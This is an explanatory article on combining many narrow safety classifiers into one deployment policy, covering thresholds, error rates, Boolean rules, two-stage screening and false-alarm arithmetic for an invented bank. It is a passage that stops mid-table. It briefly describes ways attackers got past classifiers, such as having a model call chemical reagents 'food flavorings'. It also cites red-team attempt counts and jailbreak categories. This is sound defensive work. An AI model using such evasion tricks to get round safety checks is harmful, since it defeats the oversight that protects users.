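# Combining many narrow safety classifiers into one deployment policy

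## From a detector's score to a decision about a request

Companies that deploy AI assistants often run smaller programs alongside the language model to check what goes in and what comes out. One program may look for signs of suicidal intent, another for payment card numbers. Each is a detector, a narrow safety classifier that takes a message, a reply, a command to another program or a record of the model's internal state, and outputs a score for one concept. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), by Claude's maker Anthropic, describes running a number of these classifiers at once during a conversation, each for a specific type of harm. A score has no effect until someone decides how high it must be to count, what the system does then, and which response takes priority when two detectors call for different ones. These decisions make up a deployment policy.

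### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a pattern matcher, which tests whether a text contains a string of a given form. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* says that Presidio, an open-source tool for finding personal data, recognises card numbers by a digit pattern plus a checksum. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a similar detector in the company's compliance software, which looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test. The test doubles every second digit, counting back from the second-to-last, and subtracts nine from any result above nine. The number passes if all the resulting digits add up to a multiple of ten. One in ten random digit strings passes, so an order reference of the right length can occasionally be mistaken for a card number.

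Most harms have no fixed form, so a small text classifier learns to detect them from examples. People label thousands of messages as safe or unsafe, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this training doesn't include the written policy behind the labels. The classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

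OpenAI announced an alternative, a language model that takes a written policy and a message together and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so changing the policy means editing a document. This takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 percent of total compute on such safety reasoning. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

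A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of the assistant's model as input. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. The simplest probe, used as a baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages over all the tokens. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The Google DeepMind team estimates that its better probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Probes are weak on input unlike their training data. The team's averaging probe missed 13.7 percent of short requests for help with cyberattacks, and 99.1 percent of attack requests inside very long prompts, where a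 few suspicious tokens barely change the average.

### Where a detector sits

Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four places where a detector can act. Two are the user's input and the final output. The other two exist only for agents, which are assistants that can operate other software. They are the tool call, which is the action and data the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the tool response, which is what the tool returns. For example, a bank's agent might make a tool call to transfer money, and a detector at that point can stop the transfer before it happens.

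A detector's position determines what evidence it has. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that an input check can block a message before the company pays for a reply, while an output check can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Either can fail because it lacks the other half of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless without the question. Anthropic then replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that takes both sides of the exchange. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half and raised computing costs by 50 percent.

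### Thresholds and error rates

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, a study of one commercial-style filter, is a useful example because its version of this step is simple.

The basic rule in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) is to block an input *x* when its harmfulness score *p(x)* is at or above a threshold *τ*, and otherwise send it to the model. A detector fires when its score reaches its threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a detector fire more often, so it lets fewer harmful messages through but blocks more legitimate ones.

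Suppose a detector runs on 10,100 test messages, of which 100 are harmful, with these results:

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate messages | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get past the detector, 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags, 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 90 out of 140, or about 64 percent. Each figure has a different denominator, and most confusion about detector quality comes from mixing them up.

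Accuracy, the share of all messages that a detector classifies correctly, doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. In a test of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, a detector that never fires is 90 percent accurate, with no false alarms and a miss rate of 100 percent. A detector that fires on all 100 harmful messages and on 100 legitimate ones is also 90 percent accurate, but it misses nothing and has a false alarm rate of 11 percent. On ToxicChat, a public collection of user messages, a detector that never fired would be about 93 percent accurate, because about 7 percent of the prompts are toxic by Artificial Analysis's count.

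A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a detector for conversations about nuclear weapons that was 96.2 percent accurate on synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. These figures are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If all the errors had fallen on the legitimate prompts instead, the same accuracy would have meant a false alarm rate of about 14 percent. In live traffic, where nuclear conversations of any kind are rare, the detector raised false alarms, including some on people discussing news from the Middle East.

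A false alarm rate holds only for the traffic it was measured on. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary short prompts but 12.75 percent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The rate can also vary by language. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available text classifier, flagged 16.2 percent of safe prompts in a group of mostly European languages and 68.5 percent in a group of South Asian ones.

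Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for Taiwanese usage, tracks false alarms because they spoiled the user's experience and raised maintenance costs in deployment. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses and 2 on false alarms over harmless look-alikes. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, so almost everyone affected by a false alarm is an ordinary user. A hospital or a children's service might reasonably give misses more weight than false alarms.

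### Rules, actions, precedence and defaults

A rule pairs a condition with an action. The condition can combine detector outputs with other facts, such as whether a customer has logged in. When the condition is met, the system allows the request, refuses it, gives a prepared reply, or sends the request to a human. The rule is separate from the detector. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the same distinction, with the classifier supplying a signal and the application choosing the response. Some products offer variations on these actions. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes masking personal data and letting the rest of a reply through, and Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the reply away from harm.

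Several rules may apply to one message. Suppose a bank customer writes that he has lost his savings on shares, cannot go on, and wonders whether to sell what is left. A rule against investment advice calls for a refusal, while a rule about self-harm calls for a prepared reply with a crisis line. Precedence is the convention that determines which rule to follow, and a bad convention could seriously harm this customer. When no rule applies, the default is either to permit the request (default-allow) or to refuse it (default-deny).

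AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a complete policy of this type, in which the default is to allow and a single block overrides any number of passes. All the configured checks run on the user's message in parallel. If any intervenes, the user gets a prepared message and the system discards the model's work. Otherwise, the model's reply goes through the checks configured for replies, and if none intervenes, the user receives the reply unchanged.

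One whole set of rules can also take precedence over another. On Microsoft's platform, the controls a developer assigns to an agent completely replace those on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's controls check the user's input and the final output for violence but don't cover tools, so tool calls and tool responses go unchecked for violence regardless of the model's settings.

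### Why organisations use many narrow detectors

Different people understand, and are responsible for, different risks, which is one reason to use many narrow classifiers even though one large model could in principle judge every message against every concern. In a bank, the fraud department knows what a scam looks like and the compliance lawyers know where general information turns into regulated advice. The nuclear detector is an extreme case because Anthropic could hardly have written its list of warning signs alone. Government specialists supplied the list, at a level of secrecy that let them share it, and later checked the detector's scores on test prompts.

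Separate detectors are also easier to maintain. A team can test its detector on the harm it covers, move its threshold, or replace it without retraining the other detectors or the assistant. This flexibility comes more from having separate labels than from having separate software. *HaloGuard 1.0* is a single model that covers 29 harmful policies, but each label has its own threshold, so the riskiest categories can run with fewer misses and the others with fewer false alarms. When verdicts are combined, such a model works like several separate detectors.

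Vendors' instructions also give customers a reason to put exceptions in the rules. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* tells customers to define each forbidden topic crisply and warns them against definitions that contain exceptions, such as everything except medical information, so any exceptions have to go somewhere else.

### An invented bank

A hypothetical bank's customer assistant receives one million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are legitimate. The bank runs 30 detectors, each for a different harm. Every detector has a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent and a miss rate of 10 percent on its own harm. Real detectors would have different rates, but equal rates keep the arithmetic simple.

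The scale is realistic. *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports that Bank of America customers used its assistant, Erica, nearly 700 million times in 2025, or about 1.9 million times a day. Thirty is also the maximum number of denied topics that AWS allows in one guardrail, and AWS uses a bank as its example of a customer who might want them. The error rates are close to those of the probe that had 0.5 percent false alarms on ordinary prompts and missed 8.1 percent of short attacks. Other systems have lower and higher error rates. The two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused only 0.05 percent of production traffic, while the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model averaged 4.3 percent false alarms and 9.5 percent misses on public benchmarks, which contain far more borderline and harmful prompts than a bank would receive. The share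 of harmful messages is the least certain number in the example, a round guess that a real bank would have to replace with its own measurement.

Even a single detector that fires on 0.5 percent of the 999,000 legitimate messages produces 4,995 false alarms a day. If the 1,000 harmful messages were spread evenly over the 30 harms, about 33 would fall under this detector, and it would catch 30, for a precision of about 0.6 percent. The detector in the table had the same two error rates but a precision of 64 percent, because harmful messages were much more common in the test.

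The errors of 30 detectors combine, so the bank has to know how many legitimate customers at least one detector stops each day and how many harmful messages get past all of them. It also has to decide what to do when several detectors fire on the same message or when rules from different departments require different actions, and ideally it finds these conflicts before a customer does. Finally, it has to decide how to handle kinds of harmful messages that no detector was built to catch.

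## Building rules out of several detectors

The simplest way to combine several detectors' outputs into one condition is Boolean logic. An OR rule acts when at least one of its detectors fires, and an AND rule acts only when all of them do. NOT keeps a rule from acting when a given detector fires. A system can also add up the detectors' scores, or run a detector that needs little compute on every message and a more compute-intensive one only on the messages the first one flags. The main alternative to all of these is a single model that checks each message against the whole written policy.

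### AND, OR and NOT

Suppose two detectors look for the same harm, and each catches 90 percent of harmful messages and falsely flags 5 percent of legitimate ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong. An AND rule, which flags a message only when both detectors do, catches 81 percent of harmful messages (0.9 × 0.9) and falsely flags 0.25 percent of legitimate ones (0.05 × 0.05). An OR rule, which flags a message when at least one detector does, catches 99 percent of harmful messages (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) and falsely flags 9.75 percent of legitimate ones (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

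| Rule | Harmful messages caught | Legitimate messages flagged | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| AND | 81% | 0.25% | 324 |
| OR | 99% | 9.75% | about 10 |

The ratio is how many times more likely a harmful message is to trigger the rule than a legitimate one, and it matters most when harm is rare. The invented bank receives 1,000 harmful and 999,000 legitimate messages a day. If all the harmful ones were of the kind these two detectors cover, AND would catch 810 of them and flag about 2,500 legitimate messages, so roughly one in four flagged messages would be harmful. OR would catch 990 and flag about 97,400 legitimate messages, so roughly one in a hundred would be harmful. OR's 180 extra catches come with about 95,000 extra false alarms. That can be a good trade if the action is mild, such as adding a crisis line's number to a reply, but it would be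 a terrible one if the action is refusal. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, which brings both rules closer to the performance of a single detector.

NOT is useful for exceptions. Suppose a bank forbids investment advice but allows general questions, such as what a bond is. Its advice detector can't distinguish the two and fires on 90 percent of both. The bank adds a second detector that fires on 90 percent of general questions and 5 percent of requests for advice, and changes the condition to "advice AND NOT general question". If the detectors' errors are independent, the rule now stops 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of general questions instead of 90 percent. It also catches fewer requests for advice, 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, because it misses any that the second detector mistakes for general questions. Customers can lower that rate further by deliberately disguising requests for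 advice as general questions.

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of OR on a small safety model of the same name from the company Fastino. The model has separate outputs for overall safety, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak techniques, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. It also has a form of NOT: if another output recognises the assistant's reply as a refusal, the system marks the reply safe even if other outputs flagged it. The team started with the overall safety output alone, then let the harm and jailbreak outputs override a "safe" verdict. They scored each version by F1, a number out of 100 that drops with both misses and false alarms.

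With both overrides, F1 rose from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench, a set of attack prompts. It fell from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation test set, where the overrides raised more false alarms on borderline prompts. The average over five test sets rose only slightly, from 87.0 to 87.3. Adding only the harm categories gave an average of 87.7, so the team kept that version. These averages probably overstate how well OR would work for a bank, where most traffic is harmless and false alarms would matter much more.

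### Adding scores and screening in two stages

AND and OR both throw away how strongly each detector fired. A weighted score keeps that information. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines a probe with a separate text classifier, using the formula

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

Each *z* is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. A logit of zero means a probability of 50 percent, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Suppose the system's threshold for refusing is a combined score of zero. If the probe outputs 2 (a probability of 88 percent) and the classifier outputs −1 (27 percent), the combined score is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the probe outputs 1 and the classifier outputs −2, the combined score is −0.35 and the system allows the exchange. An OR rule with both thresholds at zero would refuse both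 exchanges, and an AND rule would refuse neither.

The Anthropic team tested such averages on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break its safeguards. Averaging a probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either alone, and beat an average of two text classifiers. The team chose the weights on the same data it tested them on, which would normally inflate the result. But equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights probably didn't matter much.

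The system also screens in two stages to save money. A cheap detector runs on every message, and an expensive one runs only on the messages the first flags. In the basic version, the system refuses only if both stages flag the message, so the error rates are those of an AND rule. The second stage can't catch harmful messages that the first misses, so the first threshold has to be low. For example, a first stage that catches 99 percent of harmful messages and flags 10 percent of legitimate ones would be useless as a filter by itself. If a second stage catches 90 percent of harmful messages and flags 0.5 percent of legitimate ones, and the two stages' errors are independent, the combined system catches 89.1 percent of harmful messages and flags 0.05 percent of legitimate ones.

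The savings depend on how much compute the first stage uses and what share of traffic it passes on. In Anthropic's first version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If running the second stage on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the average per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounted for 77 percent of that. Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. The average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

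In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the weighted score determines whether to refuse. Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on a month of live traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal and used 3.5 percent as much compute as the previous generation. The paper contrasts this refusal rate with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic published for its original classifiers in 2025. But in the paper's comparison table, the previous generation refused only 0.073 percent and the first two-stage version 0.036 percent. The probe therefore mainly reduced compute, and refusals rose slightly compared with the first two-stage version.

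Security seems to have held up. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. They had found five in 569,000 attempts against the first two-stage version. That rate would predict 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence that the new system is stronger. All of these results are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bank of classifiers covering 30 unrelated harms would need a first stage that is sensitive to all of them, which is harder to build. One option is for the first stage to screen for topics instead of harms. OpenAI does this for biology, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns the subject before a classifier that uses more compute judges it.

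### GAVEL: rules over small concepts

Each detector described so far targets a harm. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead builds detectors for smaller concepts, mostly harmless by themselves, and defines each harm as a combination of these concepts. The idea comes from computer security, where users of intrusion-detection tools such as Snort write and share rules for recognising attacks.

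GAVEL has 23 of these concepts, which the team calls cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content or building trust. Six are behaviours, including making threats and posing as a human, and seven are topics, including taxation and personal information. For each element, the team had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples. They then gave each example to the model they wanted to monitor, usually the open model Mistral-7B, told it to think about the element while revising the example, and recorded its activations as it wrote.

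A small neural network learned from these recordings to recognise the elements. This multi-label classifier gives each of the 23 elements its own probability, so it can detect several at once. Each training example contained only one element, but the classifier still found overlapping elements in 54 percent of the malicious dialogues it detected. It adds less than 1 percent to the model's time per token.

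The elements of a scam may appear many sentences apart, so GAVEL keeps a record over a window of recent tokens. An element counts as present if it passed its threshold anywhere in the window, which in the experiments was usually the whole conversation. After each token, the system checks the record against nine Boolean rules, one for each kind of misuse. The rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation". The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious links, is

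create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

Suppose a user asks for an email telling customers that their accounts are locked. As the model starts writing, the "create content" detector passes its threshold and the system records it. A few lines later, the email tells the reader to click a link and confirm a password, and the system records "click or enter" too. The rule's condition is now met, so the system can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply, or alter the activations to steer the model away. If the user had asked how to recognise a phishing email, the answer would probably mention links and personal information, but the model wouldn't be writing content for someone to send, so the rule should not trigger.

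If each of the four detectors falsely fires on 5 percent of conversations, independently, at least one of the three in brackets falsely fires on 14.3 percent, but the whole rule does so on only 0.7 percent. When a legitimate user asks the assistant to write something, however, "create content" fires correctly, and the rule's false alarm rate rises back to 14.3 percent. If the user asks for a shop's newsletter that invites readers to click for new offers, both halves of the rule are true, and it fires even though no detector has made a mistake. AND therefore protects legitimate users only to the extent that legitimate conversations rarely contain all the required concepts. Applying the rule across a whole conversation weakens this protection further, because a birthday poem at the start and an instruction to click on "Settings" ten messages later also satisfy it.

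To test the rules, the team had GPT-4.1 generate 150 dialogues for each of the nine kinds of misuse, and set aside 50 of them for choosing thresholds. It also generated 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group for the rule against racist content. For comparison, the team trained a classifier on activations from whole misuse dialogues, with one category for each kind of misuse.

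| False alarm rate | GAVEL | One classifier per misuse category |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related harmless dialogues (average) | near 0% | 7% |
| UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| DialogueSum | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL's rules raised almost no false alarms on the closely related dialogues. The highest rate was 2 percent, for elections and for tax scams. The comparison classifier had a false alarm rate of 7 percent, and more than half of that came from phishing, where it flagged 35 percent of harmless dialogues. GAVEL also had a higher balanced accuracy, 96 percent against 92. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless dialogues left alone.

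The order reverses on ordinary conversations that the team didn't write for the test. GAVEL did worse than the comparison classifier on both UltraChat, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. An assistant that interrupted 8.8 percent of legitimate conversations would interrupt about one in eleven. The most likely explanation is that people often ask an assistant to write things. "Create content" is a condition in four of the nine rules, so it would often be true in UltraChat and rarely in DialogueSum. The thresholds may also have suited the team's own dialogues better than other people's.

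The near-zero figure should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The same language model wrote both the training examples and the test dialogues, so the test dialogues may be unusually tidy. False alarm rates also differ between tests in the same paper. The rule for e-commerce scams has a rate of zero in the main comparison, 4 percent in another and 14 percent in a third. Nine rules are also too few to show what happens when many authors write rules that overlap.

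Some of the rules are also broader than the harms they are meant to catch. The elections rule is "create content AND electoral politics", which also covers a neutral voter guide or a school essay. When the team had GPT-4 judge the dialogues using the rule definitions, it caught 85 percent of the election misuse but flagged 30 percent of the harmless election dialogues. Without the definitions, it caught 66 percent of the misuse and flagged none of the harmless dialogues. GAVEL's false alarm rate on elections was only 1 or 2 percent, so its detectors must be responding to something narrower than the rule's wording. That helped in this test, but an auditor can't tell exactly what the system will stop by reading the rule. None of the nine rules uses NOT, although GAVEL's rule language allows it and the elections rule would clearly benefit from an exception.

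GAVEL has a stronger case on maintenance than on accuracy. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements triggered it and at which tokens, and can change the rule without retraining anything. Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes new elements and rules from a description. Without manual tuning, its rules caught 97 percent of the political-risk examples from an outside test set and 76 percent of the phishing examples from another. Those tests didn't measure false alarms, and the UltraChat result suggests that such rules need to be checked for them.

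### One model for the whole policy

Instead of writing Boolean rules, a company could give its written policy to one capable guard model, which would handle the exceptions and combinations itself. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, with 61,699 distinct rules. Language models wrote and cross-checked the material, and human experts reviewed samples. The guard model reads a conversation and a policy and must list every rule the conversation violates, usually about six.

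Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. In the first, the guard can judge every rule separately. The second adds exceptions that waive other rules, and conditions that make them stricter. The third has the same structure but uses invented concepts that the policy defines, so the guard can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

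| | Separate rules (16 on average) | Exceptions and conditions (29) | Invented concepts (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Part of the decline is due to length. With 16 rules, a model that judges each one correctly 96.2 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole list right in about 54 percent of cases. With 29 rules and the same accuracy per rule, it would get 33 percent, which is close to what GPT-5.5 scored. So GPT-5.5 may have had little trouble with the exceptions themselves. The same calculation predicts 32 percent for Grok 4.3 and 18 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, OpenAI's open model for judging messages against a written policy. Both scored far lower, so the interactions between rules did hurt them. The invented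 concepts hurt every model, including GPT-5.5, which scored below the 28 percent predicted from length alone.

When the rules were separate, models often made mistakes by matching a keyword and overlooking who was speaking. For instance, they treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. When the rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because of a single suggestive phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most on the hardest policies.

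Some deployments don't need an exact list of broken rules. A bank that refuses anything that breaks a rule only has to know whether the list is empty. The exact list matters when different rules lead to different actions, such as a refusal for investment advice and a crisis line for self-harm. Newer models would probably score higher. Zhang and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, so it's unclear how well a trained compliance officer would do.

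The best evidence for narrow detectors in *SafePyramid* comes from a second test, where models judged one rule at a time. On a score that also gives credit for near matches, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B improved from 23.6 to 52.4 percent, almost level with GPT-5.5, which rose only from 54.2 to 55.5. Smaller guard models can apparently judge single rules much better than they can keep track of a whole policy. But the test also supplied the exceptions and conditions relevant to each rule. In a real deployment, someone has to work out those connections first, which is the same job as writing the Boolean rules. Judging rules separately also takes one call per rule for each message, so a bank with 30 rules and a million messages a day would need 30 million calls a day.

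A guard that is given the policy also has to apply it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting the rule or swapping it for another. In one example, a company keeps personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but still flags it when the rule is deleted. This is expected for most of the guards tested, because they never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and picked out the governing clause 91 to 95 percent of the time. Yet when the team replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct, the guard changed its verdict in only 7.1 percent of cases.

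The team then built a test that no model can pass by reading only the rule or only the case. It pairs two rules with two cases, so that each case violates one rule and complies with the other. Guessing gets all four combinations right 6.25 percent of the time. Latent Policy Guard got all four right 1 percent of the time, and a general language model that had to answer in a single token never did. When the same language model could reason first, it got 74.4 percent, though it was tested on only 40 of the 200 sets. A company that wants to change its guard's behaviour by editing a document therefore probably needs a guard that reasons before answering, which costs more to run. If the system instead applies explicit rules to detectors, editing a rule is certain to change its behaviour.

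In this audit, Sadhu and colleagues also found that a model that only counts words, without seeing the policy, could rank violations above compliant cases in the *SafePyramid* benchmark about 90 percent of the time. A high score on the benchmark wouldn't prove that a guard had applied the policy, though the low scores are harder to dismiss.

A system can combine the two approaches by using a model to answer small factual questions and ordinary code to apply the logic. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. The system breaks a written policy into elementary statements, checks each against a description of the objects in the picture and how they relate, and runs a program that combines the answers. It beat the strongest alternative by 9.8 F1 points on average. This is encouraging for policies with many exceptions, but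 the result comes from one image benchmark and may not carry over to conversations.

One model can also be trained to replace many. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian et al., 2025) compared small classifiers that each learned a single policy with one small classifier that learned many. The shared model had the higher average F1, 90.5 against 82.0 on seven public test sets and 88.5 against 87.3 on four made by the authors' company, DynamoAI. It did slightly worse on the company's test for prompt injection (hiding instructions to the model in its input). A model made by averaging the weights of both kinds of classifier did best overall.

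This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning many policies together. The shared model was first trained on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, while each single-policy model was trained on at most 5,000 examples, so the extra data could explain much of the gain. The shared model checks a message against one policy at a time. A bank that replaced 30 separate classifiers with it would probably get more accurate results, but would still have to combine 30 results for every message.

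## How false alarms add up across detectors

Each of the invented bank's 30 detectors falsely flags 0.5 percent of legitimate messages. If a single flag is enough to block a message, a customer gets an answer only when none of the 30 detectors flags it. The number of customers the bank wrongly turns away then depends on the 30 false-alarm rates and on how often the detectors falsely flag the same messages.

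### The formula and its bounds

This is an OR rule with 30 detectors instead of two. If the false alarms are independent, a legitimate message gets past all 30 with probability 0.995 to the power of 30, or 0.860, and the bank refuses the other 14.0 percent. For *n* detectors with false alarm rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the combined rate is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

| Number of detectors | 0.1% each | 0.5% each | 1% each |
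|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 14.0% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.4% |

Two bounds hold even without independence. *P* can't be lower than the highest rate of any single detector, because the stack refuses everything that detector flags. For the bank, *P* would be this low, 0.5 percent, if all 30 detectors flagged the same legitimate messages. *P* also can't exceed the sum of the rates, 15 percent, which the bank would reach if no legitimate message set off more than one detector. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the same bounds for one detector that checks a task repeatedly.

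Of 999,000 legitimate messages a day, the bank would refuse between 4,995 and 149,850, or about 139,500 if the detectors' false alarms are independent. The estimate under independence is close to the upper bound whenever the detectors' false alarm rates add up to a small total, as the bank's 15 percent does. If the bank assumes independence, it may therefore overestimate its false alarms by a lot, but it can't underestimate them by much.

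Some real detectors raise false alarms fairly close to independently. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested detectors of fraud against AI agents that make payments. It reports that seven detectors, each set to flag 10 percent of legitimate activity, together flagged 47 percent. They would flag 52 percent if their false alarms were independent, and at most 70 percent if their false alarms never overlapped. Small rates also add up quickly in much simpler systems. GAVEL's nine rules need to average only about 1 percent each to produce its 8.8 percent false alarm rate on UltraChat.

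### How many flagged messages are harmful

Each day, the bank's stack catches about 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and refuses about 139,500 legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.64 percent, or one harmful message per 156 flagged.

That is almost the same precision as a single detector's, because going from one detector to 30 multiplied both the catches and the false alarms by nearly 30. Adding detectors for equally common harms leaves precision roughly unchanged but increases the number of customers affected. Adding detectors for rare harms lowers precision. If the bank added a 31st detector, with the same error rates, for a harm that occurs once a day, it would refuse about 4,300 more legitimate customers a day and catch an average of 0.9 more harmful messages. That could be worthwhile for bomb threats, particularly if the bank's response is milder than a refusal.

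This argument comes from intrusion detection, the field that builds software to spot attacks on computer systems. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of such software. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records are suspicious.

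Even a detector that catches all of those records needs a false alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70 percent of them still has 58 percent real alarms. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson also cited studies of power station and paper mill operators, which suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

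The share of harmful messages matters just as much in newer systems. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model used to detect agents breaking their instructions caught 95.4 percent of the bad cases and had a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent. About 8 percent of the test cases were bad, so 60 percent of its alarms were real. At the bank's rate of one harmful message in 1,000, 1.7 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

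For half of the messages the detectors flag to be harmful, together they could raise only 900 false alarms a day, or 0.09 percent of legitimate traffic. Split evenly, that would be 0.003 percent per detector, or about one legitimate message in 33,000.

Sending flagged messages to human reviewers instead of refusing them is expensive at this scale. At one minute per message, the bank would need about 290 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Srivastava and Paul's agents made payments with a median value of $0.007, so at an assumed $1 per review, reviewing the median payment would cost about 143 times its value. Srivastava and Paul conclude that at these prices a person should examine an agent only after enough evidence against it has accumulated. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes waiting before acting on an alarm, since most alarms concern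 innocent users.

*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, estimates how false alarms add up across seven safeguards. If each safeguard could refuse a request by itself, the combined false alarm rate would be 7.8 percent. If a single alarm only raises a risk score, the estimate falls to about 2.6 percent. Both figures come from a model of the system rather than from measurements.

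The invented bank can't easily copy this approach, because its detectors detect different harms. If it refused a message only when at least two detectors fired, its false alarms would fall from 139,500 a day to about 9,900, assuming independent errors. But a scam message usually sets off only the scam detector, so the bank would catch about 120 harmful messages a day instead of 900. Requiring a second alarm works much better when several detectors cover the same harm, or when a harmful user is likely to trigger the same detector again.

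### False alarm rates of current guards

A rate of 0.5 percent is low for a general-purpose guard model, especially on requests that sound harmful. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) compared two guards made by their chip start-up, exstill.ai, with four public ones. The table shows the share of prompts each guard flagged in two collections of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. The last column shows each guard's F1 score for recognising unsafe English prompts, where higher is better.

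| Guard | PHTest | OR-Bench, hardest 1,000 | F1 on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (exstill.ai) | 9.8% | 7.2% | 88.9 |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (exstill.ai) | 20.0% | 14.9% | 88.0 |
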